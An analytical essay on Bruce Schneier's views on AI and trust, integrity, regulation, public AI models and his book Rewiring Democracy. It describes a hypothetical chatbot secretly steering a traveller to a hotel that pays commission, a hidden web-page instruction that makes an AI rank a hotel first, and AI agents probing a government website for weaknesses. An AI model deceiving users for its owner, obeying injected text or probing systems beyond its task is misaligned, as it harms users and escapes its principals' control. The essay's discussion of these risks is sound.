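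The distinction revises his 2012 book *Liars and Outliers*, which described four systems that induce people to be trustworthy: morals, concern for reputation, laws, and security technologies. He says he missed then that morals and reputation work from person to person, while laws and technologies compel strangers to behave and can therefore support a large society. For example, a borrower once needed to know a banker but can now choose among many lenders, with an algorithm deciding on the loan. Schneier admits that rules on this scale mostly fail to account for context and have prejudices built in. When Schneier (2023) posted *AI and Trust* on his blog that December, a reader called Matthias U commented that a borrower rejected by the algorithm no longer has anybody to appeal to.

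Schneier's Uber example blurs his distinction. He says driving a taxi used to be one of the country's most dangerous jobs, and Uber changed that by keeping drivers and passengers under surveillance and having them rate each other. But star ratings are a form of reputation, which technology has extended to strangers. A company that depends on its reputation may therefore have some reason to behave well even where no law requires it to.

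People often extend interpersonal trust to companies, which encourage this with mascots and chatty social media accounts. Schneier calls this a category error, because a company is a service and will be as immoral as the law and its reputation allow. He expects people to make the same error more readily with AI, because they tend to judge what something is by how it appears. A chatbot talks like a person, even though the system that runs it is as impersonal as a bureaucracy.

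### A hotel that pays a commission

Schneier asks whether a chatbot recommends a hotel because it is the best deal or because the chatbot's owner has taken a kickback. In an invented example, a traveller asks for a quiet room near a conference. One hotel charges $150 and pays the AI company nothing. Another, slightly worse, charges $180 and pays the company $20 per booking. The chatbot recommends the second hotel and praises its breakfast. The traveller pays $30 more for a worse room and the company earns $20, though everything the chatbot said was true. Schneier calls such a service a double agent, because it appears to work for its user while secretly working for its owner as well.

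It would be more useful for a traveller to ask what stops the company from taking the $20 than to ask whether the chatbot means well. A traveller who thinks of the chatbot as a friend will ask the second question, and the chatbot's manner suggests that it does mean well.

Schneier reasons from Google, Instagram and Amazon, which already sell placement, and cites no case of a chatbot recommending something in return for a kickback. He gives reasons to expect worse from AI. Paid placement is harder to notice in a conversation than on a page of results, where the user at least sees some alternatives. A personal assistant would also know its user's moods and habits, and could choose the argument most likely to work. In 2025 he made power a separate reason. People have to rely on the local police whether or not the police deserve it, and he expects that people will have to rely on AI in the same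 way.

A reader called minimax thought this "the least threatening threat", since travel agents take kickbacks too. The comparison is fair, but it doesn't refute Schneier, who wants AI to follow the sort of rules that already bind doctors and accountants. A travel agent's bias also affects only that agent's customers, while one setting in a popular chatbot could affect millions. The chatbot could give each customer a different pretext, so even customers who compared notes might not notice the bias. Reputation is a weak restraint here because a company's reputation suffers only if people discover the cheating.

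Companies choose to make chatbots human-like, and Schneier says they could make them look more like search engines. In *Reclaiming AI for the Public Good* (2026), he repeats the point and adds that chatbots flatter people because companies want market share. In 2023, a reader distressed by Bing Chat's use of the first person thought a rule against it would be simple. Such a rule would remove one reason people mistake chatbots for friends, but companies could still take commissions on what chatbots recommend, just as Google and Amazon sell placement without posing as friends.

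### Integrity, the 2025 addition

In his 2025 text, also titled *AI and Trust*, Schneier warns about outsiders as well as an AI's owners. In 2024 he had listed confidentiality, integrity and availability side by side, but here he predicts that integrity will be the key security problem of the next decade. He reasons that an attacker will first try to change what an AI tells people, then try to eavesdrop if that fails, and try to disrupt the system if neither works. An AI that advises on a trade negotiation may be very accurate, but nobody will trust it if a foreign government could have altered its answers.

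Integrity traditionally means that nobody has tampered with the data. Schneier widens it to mean that data and computation are correct and complete from collection to deletion, so an honest mistake can also be a breach. By this definition, the undo button is an integrity system. He says most modern attacks on AI are attacks on integrity. Stickers on a road sign can make a self-driving car misread it. Prompt injection works because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. A hotel that didn't want to pay commission could hide an instruction in its web page for any AI reading it to rank the hotel first, and the traveller would get bad advice even though the assistant's maker was honest.

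Integrity does not solve the problem of the double agent. A chatbot that nobody has tampered with, and that follows its owner's instructions, will still recommend the hotel that pays the owner. In his 2025 version, Schneier therefore says more about outsiders but less about owners, because he leaves out the duty of loyalty. He does still ask for laws on how far an AI may spy on its user and when it may manipulate them. He also describes an "Active Wallet", an assistant he is helping to develop, which would keep a person's data in one store and let apps use it only with permission. That would take the data out of companies' control, but the assistant would still depend on a model that somebody owns.

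The Berkman Klein Center's *The AI Agents of Tomorrow Need Data Integrity* (2025) summarises an essay in which Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer divide integrity into input, processing, storage and contextual integrity. Contextual integrity is the least familiar. In *Building Trustworthy AI Agents*, Schneier (2025) complains that personal assistants cannot distinguish who people are from who they have been. For example, a record that someone drinks may be accurate when an assistant stores it but badly misleading after that person stops.

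He devoted a talk at the RSA Conference on 25 March 2026 to integrity. SC Media's *RSAC 2026* (2026) reports that he wanted to revive "integrous", an adjective last seen in print in the mid-seventeenth century, to describe systems that have integrity. His examples from outside computing included double-entry bookkeeping and peer review. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows machines around the world, and he counted this as a security failure even though there was no attacker.

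His other example, the 2020 SolarWinds attack, shows how hard it is to guarantee integrity. Digital signatures are one of his standard integrity tools, but the malicious SolarWinds updates had valid signatures because the attackers altered the software before the company signed it. A signature proves that the software has not changed since it was signed, but to trust the software, a customer would also need assurance about every earlier step.

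Schneier says integrous design includes authenticating sources, validating data, giving each program only the access it needs, and strictly separating content from commands. An audience member noted that some mainframes already execute each instruction two or three times at once to eliminate errors. This works well against random hardware faults, but two copies of a model that read the same hidden sentence could both follow it and choose the same wrong hotel. Separating content from commands would address the cause, but it is difficult in a language model, where both are text, so limiting access is more practical for now. For example, an assistant that reads strangers' web pages does not need permission to make payments.

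### Whom the law should bind

At the 2025 keynote, someone asked what could be done about insecure AI without regulation. "Nothing. You're screwed," Schneier replied, according to an attendee's account, *What Magic Johnson and Bruce Schneier Taught Us at RSAC 2025* (2025). The attendee found the line funny and grim. It was an exaggeration, since companies can take most of the steps he listed in 2026 without a law. He argues more convincingly that the market gives them too little reason to do so.

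Schneier wants laws that make companies disclose when they are using AI, how they trained it and what biases it has. The traveller might then learn about the commission. His 2023 proposal went further, calling for "data fiduciaries" with a legal duty to act in the interests of the people whose data they hold, similar to the duty doctors, lawyers and accountants have to their clients. If the duty covered recommendations, steering the traveller to a worse hotel for $20 would breach it. A regulator might find the duty easier to enforce against software than against people, because it could run the same request with and without the commission. One reader objected that police raid lawyers' offices and courts compel lawyers to testify, and a duty that binds companies would indeed not protect anyone from the state.

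Schneier says that countries writing AI laws, with the EU furthest along, "try to regulate the AIs and not the humans behind them". He repeated this in 2025, after the EU had passed its AI Act, but it is wrong. The Act places its duties on "providers", who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and on "deployers", who use them in their work. Providers must make sure that people know when they are talking to a machine, and fines for the worst violations can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. In 2023 a reader called StephenM asked whether regulating AI really differed from regulating the organisations that control it. Under this law the two differ very little, since only people and organisations can be fined.

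The Act contains part of what Schneier asked for in 2025. It requires providers of high-risk systems to protect them against manipulated training data and deceptive inputs, which are integrity attacks, though the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. A fairer criticism is that the Act creates no general duty of loyalty to users. It bans manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm, and $30 on a hotel bill would probably not count.

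American proposals would also bind companies. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major bills before Congress. None had become law by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to Schneier's principle that a human is always responsible, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

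A case from June 2026 shows what such liability might cover. AI agents looking for a public health statistic ran into errors on an Australian government website, probed it for weaknesses and fetched the file from a test server. In *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*, Schneier (2026) objected to headlines about "rogue" AI, partly because the file was public and partly because calling the AI rogue excuses whoever gave the agents their task, often the AI company itself.

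The bills otherwise differ from what Schneier wants. In *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) include government screening of frontier models among popular proposals that overlook the larger social problem. They would rather tax AI companies' profits, enforce antitrust law and make companies pay their environmental costs. A chatbot that took commissions would probably pass a test for dangerous capabilities, so screening would not make it loyal. Taxing its owner's profits would not make it loyal either.

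All of this depends on governments, which several of Schneier's readers trust no more than they trust companies. By 2025 he was raising the same doubt, asking why governments that struggle to regulate corporations would manage to regulate AI. He answered, "But they have to," which explains why regulation matters but not how it will happen. He had earlier named international cooperation and breaking up technology monopolies as solutions, then added that neither was going to happen, according to SC Media's *Bruce Schneier tackles AI hype, NSA surveillance, and cyber 'rage fatigue'* (2025).

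### Public AI models

Schneier's last remedy is a public AI model that no company owns, "built by the public for the public". Universities, non-profits or governments would make it, and individuals could run it. Willison (2023), in *5th December 2023*, called the Harvard text a "barnstormer of an essay" and singled out the idea of public models. Such a model must be accountable to the public politically as well as through the market. A corporate model that is free to use doesn't qualify, and neither does an open-source model merely because anyone may modify it. In 2025 Schneier allowed for secret training data, such as everyone's medical records, but this is hard to reconcile with the openness he also requires, because outsiders could not check the data.

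Schneier and Sanders call the Swiss model Apertus the best example so far. Public universities, funding agencies and supercomputing centres built it together, on existing public computers that run on hydropower. Schneier and Sanders also say that all its training data was licensed for use with AI. In their technical report, its developers say they used openly available data, excluded websites that had opted out of AI crawling, and filtered out material with restrictive licences. That is a somewhat weaker claim, because a website that has not opted out has not necessarily granted a licence.

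Apertus is publicly funded and open, but its political accountability is less clear. Swiss voters can influence the budgets of the institutions that built it but have no direct say in how it behaves. It is also much weaker than the leading commercial models, and it can counterbalance them only if people use it. Its makers have no reason to take a hotel's commission, but they would still have to defend the model against the hotel's hidden sentence.

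### Runaway AI and the profit motive

In the Harvard lecture Schneier briefly discusses the fear that an AI might pursue a goal so single-mindedly that it destroys humanity. In the usual example, an AI told to make as many paper clips as possible uses up the Earth to do so. Schneier calls this "a weird fear". He cites the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, who says that maximising output whatever the consequences is every corporation's business plan, and that fears of AI are basically fears of capitalism. Another science-fiction writer, Charlie Stross, calls corporations "slow AI". In 2025 Schneier also cited David Runciman's book *The Handover*, which describes governments, too, as superhuman machines. This fits Chiang's point less well, because governments don't exist to make a profit.

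Schneier's April 2023 keynote listed AI among technologies that could have catastrophic consequences. Weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained that he did not believe in the extinction risk, had paid attention only to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and should learn not to sign group statements. That autumn, in *AI Risks*, Schneier (2023) criticised "doomsaying" and the technology elite that promotes it. These positions are consistent if he expects disasters short of extinction. In 2025 he endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In his blurb, published in MIRI's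 *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he says that sceptics and believers both need to understand the book's arguments, but not that the arguments are right.

Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to Chiang, objects that a resemblance is not evidence. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, but nobody concludes that astronomers were wrong to look for real ones. If corporations do harm because they pursue a goal that leaves out much of what people value, a more capable machine with a similar flaw should be more worrying. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says that corporations are superintelligent, but only in a limited sense, so past success in restraining them may be a poor guide to restraining something far more capable.

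In an image that Transformer's *Book Review* quotes, Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to climbers on a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but if anyone reaches the top, the ladder explodes and kills everyone. The profit motive explains why the companies climb, but a public laboratory that reached the top would set off the same explosion. Someone who accepts the image would still want to curb the profit motive, since that might slow the climb, but would not expect public ownership to make the top rung safe.

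Schneier's later work supports part of this reply. In his 2026 DEF CON essay, he compares AI to the genie who grants a wish exactly as it is worded, and to King Midas, who starved because everything he touched turned to gold. He argues that any goal people state will be incomplete, and that an AI may lack the context to fill the gaps. A charity's AI would have this problem as much as a bank's, and the agents in the Australian case probed a website even though no business plan required it. He still disagrees about which danger is greater, and worries much more about human hackers with AI than about AI acting on its own.

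A reader of the August 2026 essay with Sanders raised an objection that also applies to those hackers. The reader argued that the capabilities themselves are the problem, because nobody should have easy access to hacking or help with biological weapons, and freely available models give both to everyone. Schneier wants public models that individuals can run. Apertus is probably too weak for the objection to matter much, but a public model good enough to compete with commercial ones would give anyone the same capabilities.

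## From the talks to Rewiring Democracy

MIT Press published *Rewiring Democracy* on 21 October 2025. Schneier's co-author, Nathan Sanders, is an astrophysicist by training who has led data-science teams in the film industry and held a fellowship at the Massachusetts legislature. Legislators there file about 8,000 bills a year, and Sanders works on a platform that uses AI to explain them to people who want to influence the bills. He and Schneier were writing together by July 2023, when MIT Technology Review ran their essay *Six Ways That AI Could Change Politics*.

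Schneier said on the podcast Democracy Works (*How AI is changing democracy*, 2026) that he came to the subject from computer security by way of *A Hacker's Mind*. In the Big Think interview *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, he said that the description of democracy as an information system was his own. The four dimensions and the five areas are harder to attribute. They appear in his 2024 keynote, but he and Sanders had by then been writing together for most of a year, so influence between the talk and their joint work may have run both ways.

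Schneier also runs workshops on reimagining democracy, and held the second between the two keynotes. In his post *Second Interdisciplinary Workshop on Reimagining Democracy* (2024), he explained that everyone who attends also speaks, because he doesn't want a hierarchy of speakers and audience. One participant, Nick Couldry, argued that social media platforms are undemocratic partly because their designers optimise for scale instead of social value. Couldry's argument is awkward for Schneier, who had told the RSA Conference the same year that technology could make better forms of democracy scale. The workshops share a subject with *Rewiring Democracy*, but Schneier told the podcast that he came to the book through *A Hacker's Mind*.

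### What the book kept

The book keeps the 2023 premise that democracy is an information system but defines it differently. Virginia Eubanks's Nature review, *AI Has a Democracy Problem* (2025), quotes the new definition as a system that turns "individual preferences into group policy decisions" and then executes them "through society". This adds execution, which fits the 2024 keynote's discussion of bureaucracy, but leaves out beliefs and feedback. Feedback was part of what separated democracies from autocracies in the 2023 account, and without it the definition would also fit an autocracy whose ruler polled his subjects and carried out their wishes efficiently.

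The book's structure closely follows the 2024 keynote. According to the table of contents, five of the seven parts cover politics, legislators, administration, courts and citizens, in the same order as the talk. Schneier and Sanders moved the discussion of enforcing laws and regulations from the legal system to administration. They also split up the list of security conditions that ended the talk. The five parts begin with "background" chapters, nine in all, on subjects such as mistakes, blame, fairness and security, so many of the conditions appear beside the uses they apply to.

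Some claims became more cautious between the talks and the book. In 2024 Schneier said that "AIs can be lawyers". In the chapter on lawyers, which The Preamble adapted as *Rewiring Democracy*, he and Sanders say that AIs are "not yet up to the task" of high-stakes legal work, though they hope for improvement because many people cannot afford good lawyers. The AI arbitrator that settles disputes between business partners also reappears, with a new warning that a company selling arbitration would have reasons to favour powerful customers.

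Chapter 40, which the Contrarian published as *How to build AI for democracy*, takes up arguments from the trust lectures. In it, Schneier and Sanders ask regulators to worry less about a model's size and more about what people and organisations do with it. This is a fairer complaint than Schneier's earlier claim that the EU regulates AIs and not the humans behind them, since the EU's act does treat the computing power used to train a model as one sign of risk. Schneier and Sanders also repeat the call for public AI models, but more cautiously, acknowledging that a public model could be nationalistic and that citizens might not trust their own government to build one. They answer that voters can at least remove a government, which gives them more control than they have over a company.

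### From an AI in the pocket to a political proxy

The idea of an AI that votes for its owner is the best example of how the material developed. In April 2023 Schneier described an AI "in our pocket" that voted thousands of times a day, then immediately dropped the idea as technological solutionism. That November he put it last in a list for Harvard's Ash Center, *Ten Ways AI Will Change Democracy*, and called it a "political proxy". Voters could tell it their preferences, or it could infer them by listening to them talk and watching what they did. He thought it would greatly increase participation but make people less involved in understanding politics. In the May 2024 keynote he called it a "personal representative" that debated policy with millions of others, and he reduced his worry to one sentence about passivity.

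In chapter 38, Schneier and Sanders arrange these ideas by how much the AI does. In the mildest version, the AI only gives advice, as some websites already do after asking a voter a few questions. It could also work out its owner's position on hundreds of ballot questions. "Far more speculatively", it could cast the votes itself, and the questions would no longer need yes-or-no answers. The most radical version is the 2024 legislature of proxies. Schneier and Sanders expect the idea to appear first outside government, perhaps in investment funds that vote on company business. They also suggest that proxies could speak for children, animals and future generations, although an animal can't correct its proxy.

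Human voters can, and this is the main limit the chapter adds. The proxy asks when it isn't sure of its owner's view, and the owner decides how often it should ask. The owner can also test it by letting it guess an answer and correcting the guess. A similar rule appears in *Using AI for Political Polling*, a June 2024 essay Schneier wrote with Sanders, Aaron Berger and Eric Gong. Simulated voters would answer most questions, and real ones would answer where the AI was uncertain.

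The essay also describes an experiment that shows how the rule could fail. The four had an early ChatGPT model answer survey questions as different kinds of Americans would. Its answers matched those of real people fairly well on subjects such as abortion and the Supreme Court, but not on Ukraine. The simulated liberals mostly opposed American intervention and the simulated conservatives supported it, the reverse of what real ones thought. The model's training data stopped in September 2021, five months before Russia's full-scale invasion.

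The essay's remedy is to let the model read current news, which would supply the missing facts, and chatbots now search the web routinely. But the model's mistake was plausible, since according to the essay most experts would have expected the same answers a few years earlier. A proxy that reasoned this way might not check with its owner, and it would be most likely to go wrong just after events had changed the owner's mind.

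Chapter 38 also repeats the 2023 objections about learned helplessness and preference formation, sometimes in nearly the same words. It supports them with Aristotle's view that taking part in politics develops a person, and adds a new danger, that people might start to believe the AI's account of what they think. Schneier and Sanders suggest that people may let AIs help them deliberate "but nothing more". That is close to the role Schneier gave AI in 2023, so the book discusses the proxy at far greater length than the first talk did but doesn't recommend a much larger role for it. Sanders told Jacobsen (2025), in an interview also titled *Rewiring Democracy*, that there is a "slippery slope" from handing over one's own decisions to handing over democracy.

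Two of the benefits that the chapter suggests proxies could bring need more argument. One is that policy would become more stable if governments knew people's preferences better. But when majority preferences form a circle, as in the example of the three budgets, stability comes from not voting again. Proxies that voted continuously might never settle on a result. The other is that minorities would gain. A group outnumbered in every district would have its votes counted nationally, but it would still lose every vote that the majority cared to win. It would gain real influence only if its proxies could bargain, for instance by supporting a road in exchange for a school.

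### A practical programme

The book contains many more real cases than the talks. *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*, an essay by Schneier and Sanders summarising the book, mentions a Danish artists' collective that founded a party with an AI-generated platform, and an American federal judge who used AI to help interpret the plain meaning of words in the law. Ohio has used AI to revise its administrative code and delete millions of words. The Biden administration disclosed more than 2,000 uses of AI in federal agencies. Schneier and Sanders admit that some of their cases were publicity stunts. Neither the judge nor the councilman in Porto Alegre needed anyone's permission to use AI, a similarity the talks did not point out. Schneier and Sanders therefore argue that AI will spread fastest where the public is watching least.

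The book also replaces the open-ended questions of the talks with a four-part programme. Citizens should press for reform of the AI industry, so that it is more transparent and exploits people's data less. They should resist harmful uses, such as facial recognition that automates surveillance. Governments should use AI responsibly where it helps, for example in translation. Democracies should renovate the institutions that AI might overwhelm.

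The best example of responsible use concerns disability benefits. Sanders told Big Think that tens of thousands of Americans die each year while waiting for a payout. Schneier explained to Democracy Works that an AI could start by approving only the easy claims, with no power to refuse any. It might pay someone who didn't qualify, but it couldn't wrongly deny anyone, and officials would have more time for the hard cases. If it did well, the agency could give it harder claims and eventually let it refuse some. The plan is a good way to limit the harm from honest errors, but it does less about fraud, since applicants would soon learn what the AI approves and could use another AI to write claims to match.

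In 2023, Schneier called for redesigning government and asked his audience to ignore what was feasible. *Rewiring Democracy* narrows that call to renovation. *My Latest Book* (2025), his announcement of the book, says that it concentrates on AI in "functioning democracies", and most of the book takes their institutions as given. Sortition, one of the designs he suggested in 2023, now appears as history. According to Sanders, the book opens with the devices that ancient Greeks used to decide who would hold office.

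The sources differ on how ambitious the renovation should be. The summary essay gives a modest example, updating political advertising rules written without deepfakes in mind. But Schneier told Jacobsen that renovation felt the most urgent of the four parts, and that most of the necessary changes would have nothing to do with AI. Sanders gave gerrymandering as an example. If politicians choose their own voters, he said, better tools for learning what voters want will not matter much. Eubanks reports that the book looks to social movements to do the work, whereas in 2023 Schneier had not said who would do it. These movements would still face the powerful opponents he described then.

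### Talking about the book

Schneier and Sanders discussed the book with the political theorist Danielle Allen at the Ash Center on 22 October 2025, and with Alice Marwick at the research institute Data & Society the next day. In *More on Rewiring Democracy* (2025), Schneier called the event with Allen "particularly good". Appearances at the MIT Museum and the University of Toronto followed in December.

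In the January 2026 episode of Democracy Works, the hosts discussed the book and liked its ideas, but were less confident in its prospects. The interviewer, Jenna Spinelle, raised AI's reputation for making things up. Schneier answered that AI should be compared with the people who do the job now, and that politicians say untrue things all the time. This answer is good for a candidate who checks a speech before giving it, but weaker for a voter with six hundred ballot questions, who would use a proxy to avoid checking.

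Schneier also predicted that the big technology companies would lose power as models became cheaper to build. Chris Beem, another host, saw no reason to expect better behaviour from AI companies than from social media companies, and doubted that Washington would stand up to them. Events since then partly support both men. Sebastian Raschka reported in December 2026 that the leading model anyone could download was Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the American giants have competition, but it comes from another company, Moonshot in China. Beem also said that every citizen holds "a little sliver of sovereignty" and that no machine can take over the responsibility that comes with it. This is also an argument against political proxies, although he was not discussing them.

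### What the reviewers objected to

Several early readers liked the book. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called it "valuable, wise, and balanced" in a review that Schneier reprints in his *News in the Category "Rewiring Democracy"*. The internet pioneer Vint Cerf recommended it in a blurb on the book's Penguin Random House page, but said the authors were more optimistic than he was. The three most critical reviews make different objections.

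Eubanks sympathises with the book's goals but thinks its premise "fatally undermines" them. She argues that people form their preferences while they govern themselves, so democracy is not just a way to count them. Officials also reshape policies as they carry them out. She adds that statistical models serve unusual people badly, and that the premise assumes disagreement would disappear if everyone had good information. She calls the idea "dangerous" at a time when democracy is in retreat in many countries.

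Schneier conceded the point about preferences in 2023 and again in chapter 38. He also said in 2023 that human disagreement "goes all the way down", so he does not believe that information would resolve it. Eubanks criticises the chapter for valuing results over the process of forming opinions, but doesn't mention that Schneier and Sanders raise this objection there themselves. They treat it, however, as a risk of using proxies and not as a reason to change their definition. Her point about officials is harder to answer. The 2023 definition would have accommodated it better, because feedback from a benefits office is one way a democracy learns that a policy needs changing.

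The same is true of her complaint that the book's list of democracy's purposes omits preventing tyranny and protecting minorities. She quotes the list as "peaceful transition of power, majority rule, fair decision-making, better outcomes". Schneier's 2023 list was almost identical, except that it had "minimizing harm" and "equality" in place of majority rule.

Schneier mentioned the Nature review on his blog three days after it appeared, but only to say that he wanted more reviews. In interviews, he defends the premise on practical grounds. He told Democracy Works that it is useful for thinking about how people can manipulate a democracy and how AI will change it. That is a reasonable defence of a model, as long as nobody uses the model to decide what democracy is for.

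Lawfare's review, *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* (2025), is mostly about politics. The reviewer finds that chapter after chapter describes the good AI could do and then acknowledges that the powerful will probably benefit most. The reviewer also says that the book lists products without assessing how well they work, and that some of its recommendations seemed obsolete by the time it appeared because the Trump administration opposed regulating AI at all. The criticism about products is fair. Studies of self-represented litigants have since begun to provide evidence of how well such tools work, and so far it doesn't show that AI-written complaints win more often.

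On regulation, the authors largely agree with their critic. In chapter 40, they say that Congress appears too gridlocked to act, and they list steps others could take meanwhile, such as governments refusing to buy from untrustworthy vendors. Schneier defends the optimism as a method, although imagining a good future doesn't show how to reach it. In announcing the book, he wrote that people cannot steer towards such a future unless they can imagine it.

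The reviewer also mocks the book's seven principles for democratic AI, three of which ask that it be "meaningfully responsive", "actively debiased" and "reasonably secure". Of these three qualifiers, "actively" and "reasonably" are justified. Schneier told Jacobsen that an unbiased AI may be impossible and that nobody knows how to secure current AI against prompt injection, so demanding complete success would be meaningless. He and Sanders could still have said how much security is reasonable for, say, a benefits office.

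Malcolm Murray (2025), reviewing the book for 3 Quarks Daily in *Rewiring Democracy (But Not Too Much)*, finds it too timid. He complains that many of its examples predate modern language models, and that it backs away from its boldest ideas, including the voting proxy, as soon as it raises them. He wanted much more on deepfakes, huge numbers of autonomous agents and AI-assisted attacks on election systems. He also says it mentions the concentration of power only in passing. This last criticism is hard to understand, since the book has a chapter on AI and power, and both other reviews quote its warnings about the subject.

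Events in the year after publication gave more support to Murray's other complaints. Fortune reported in October 2026 that more than 70% of 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI did not disclose its use. CyberScoop reported in November that Britain's cyber security agency had seen "a marked rise" in attacks using AI tools, though not specifically on elections. Schneier had moved some way towards Murray's position by then. In January he told Democracy Works that fake images of the American invasion of Venezuela had spread within hours, and his August talk at DEF CON was about AIs that exploit loopholes nobody asked them to find.
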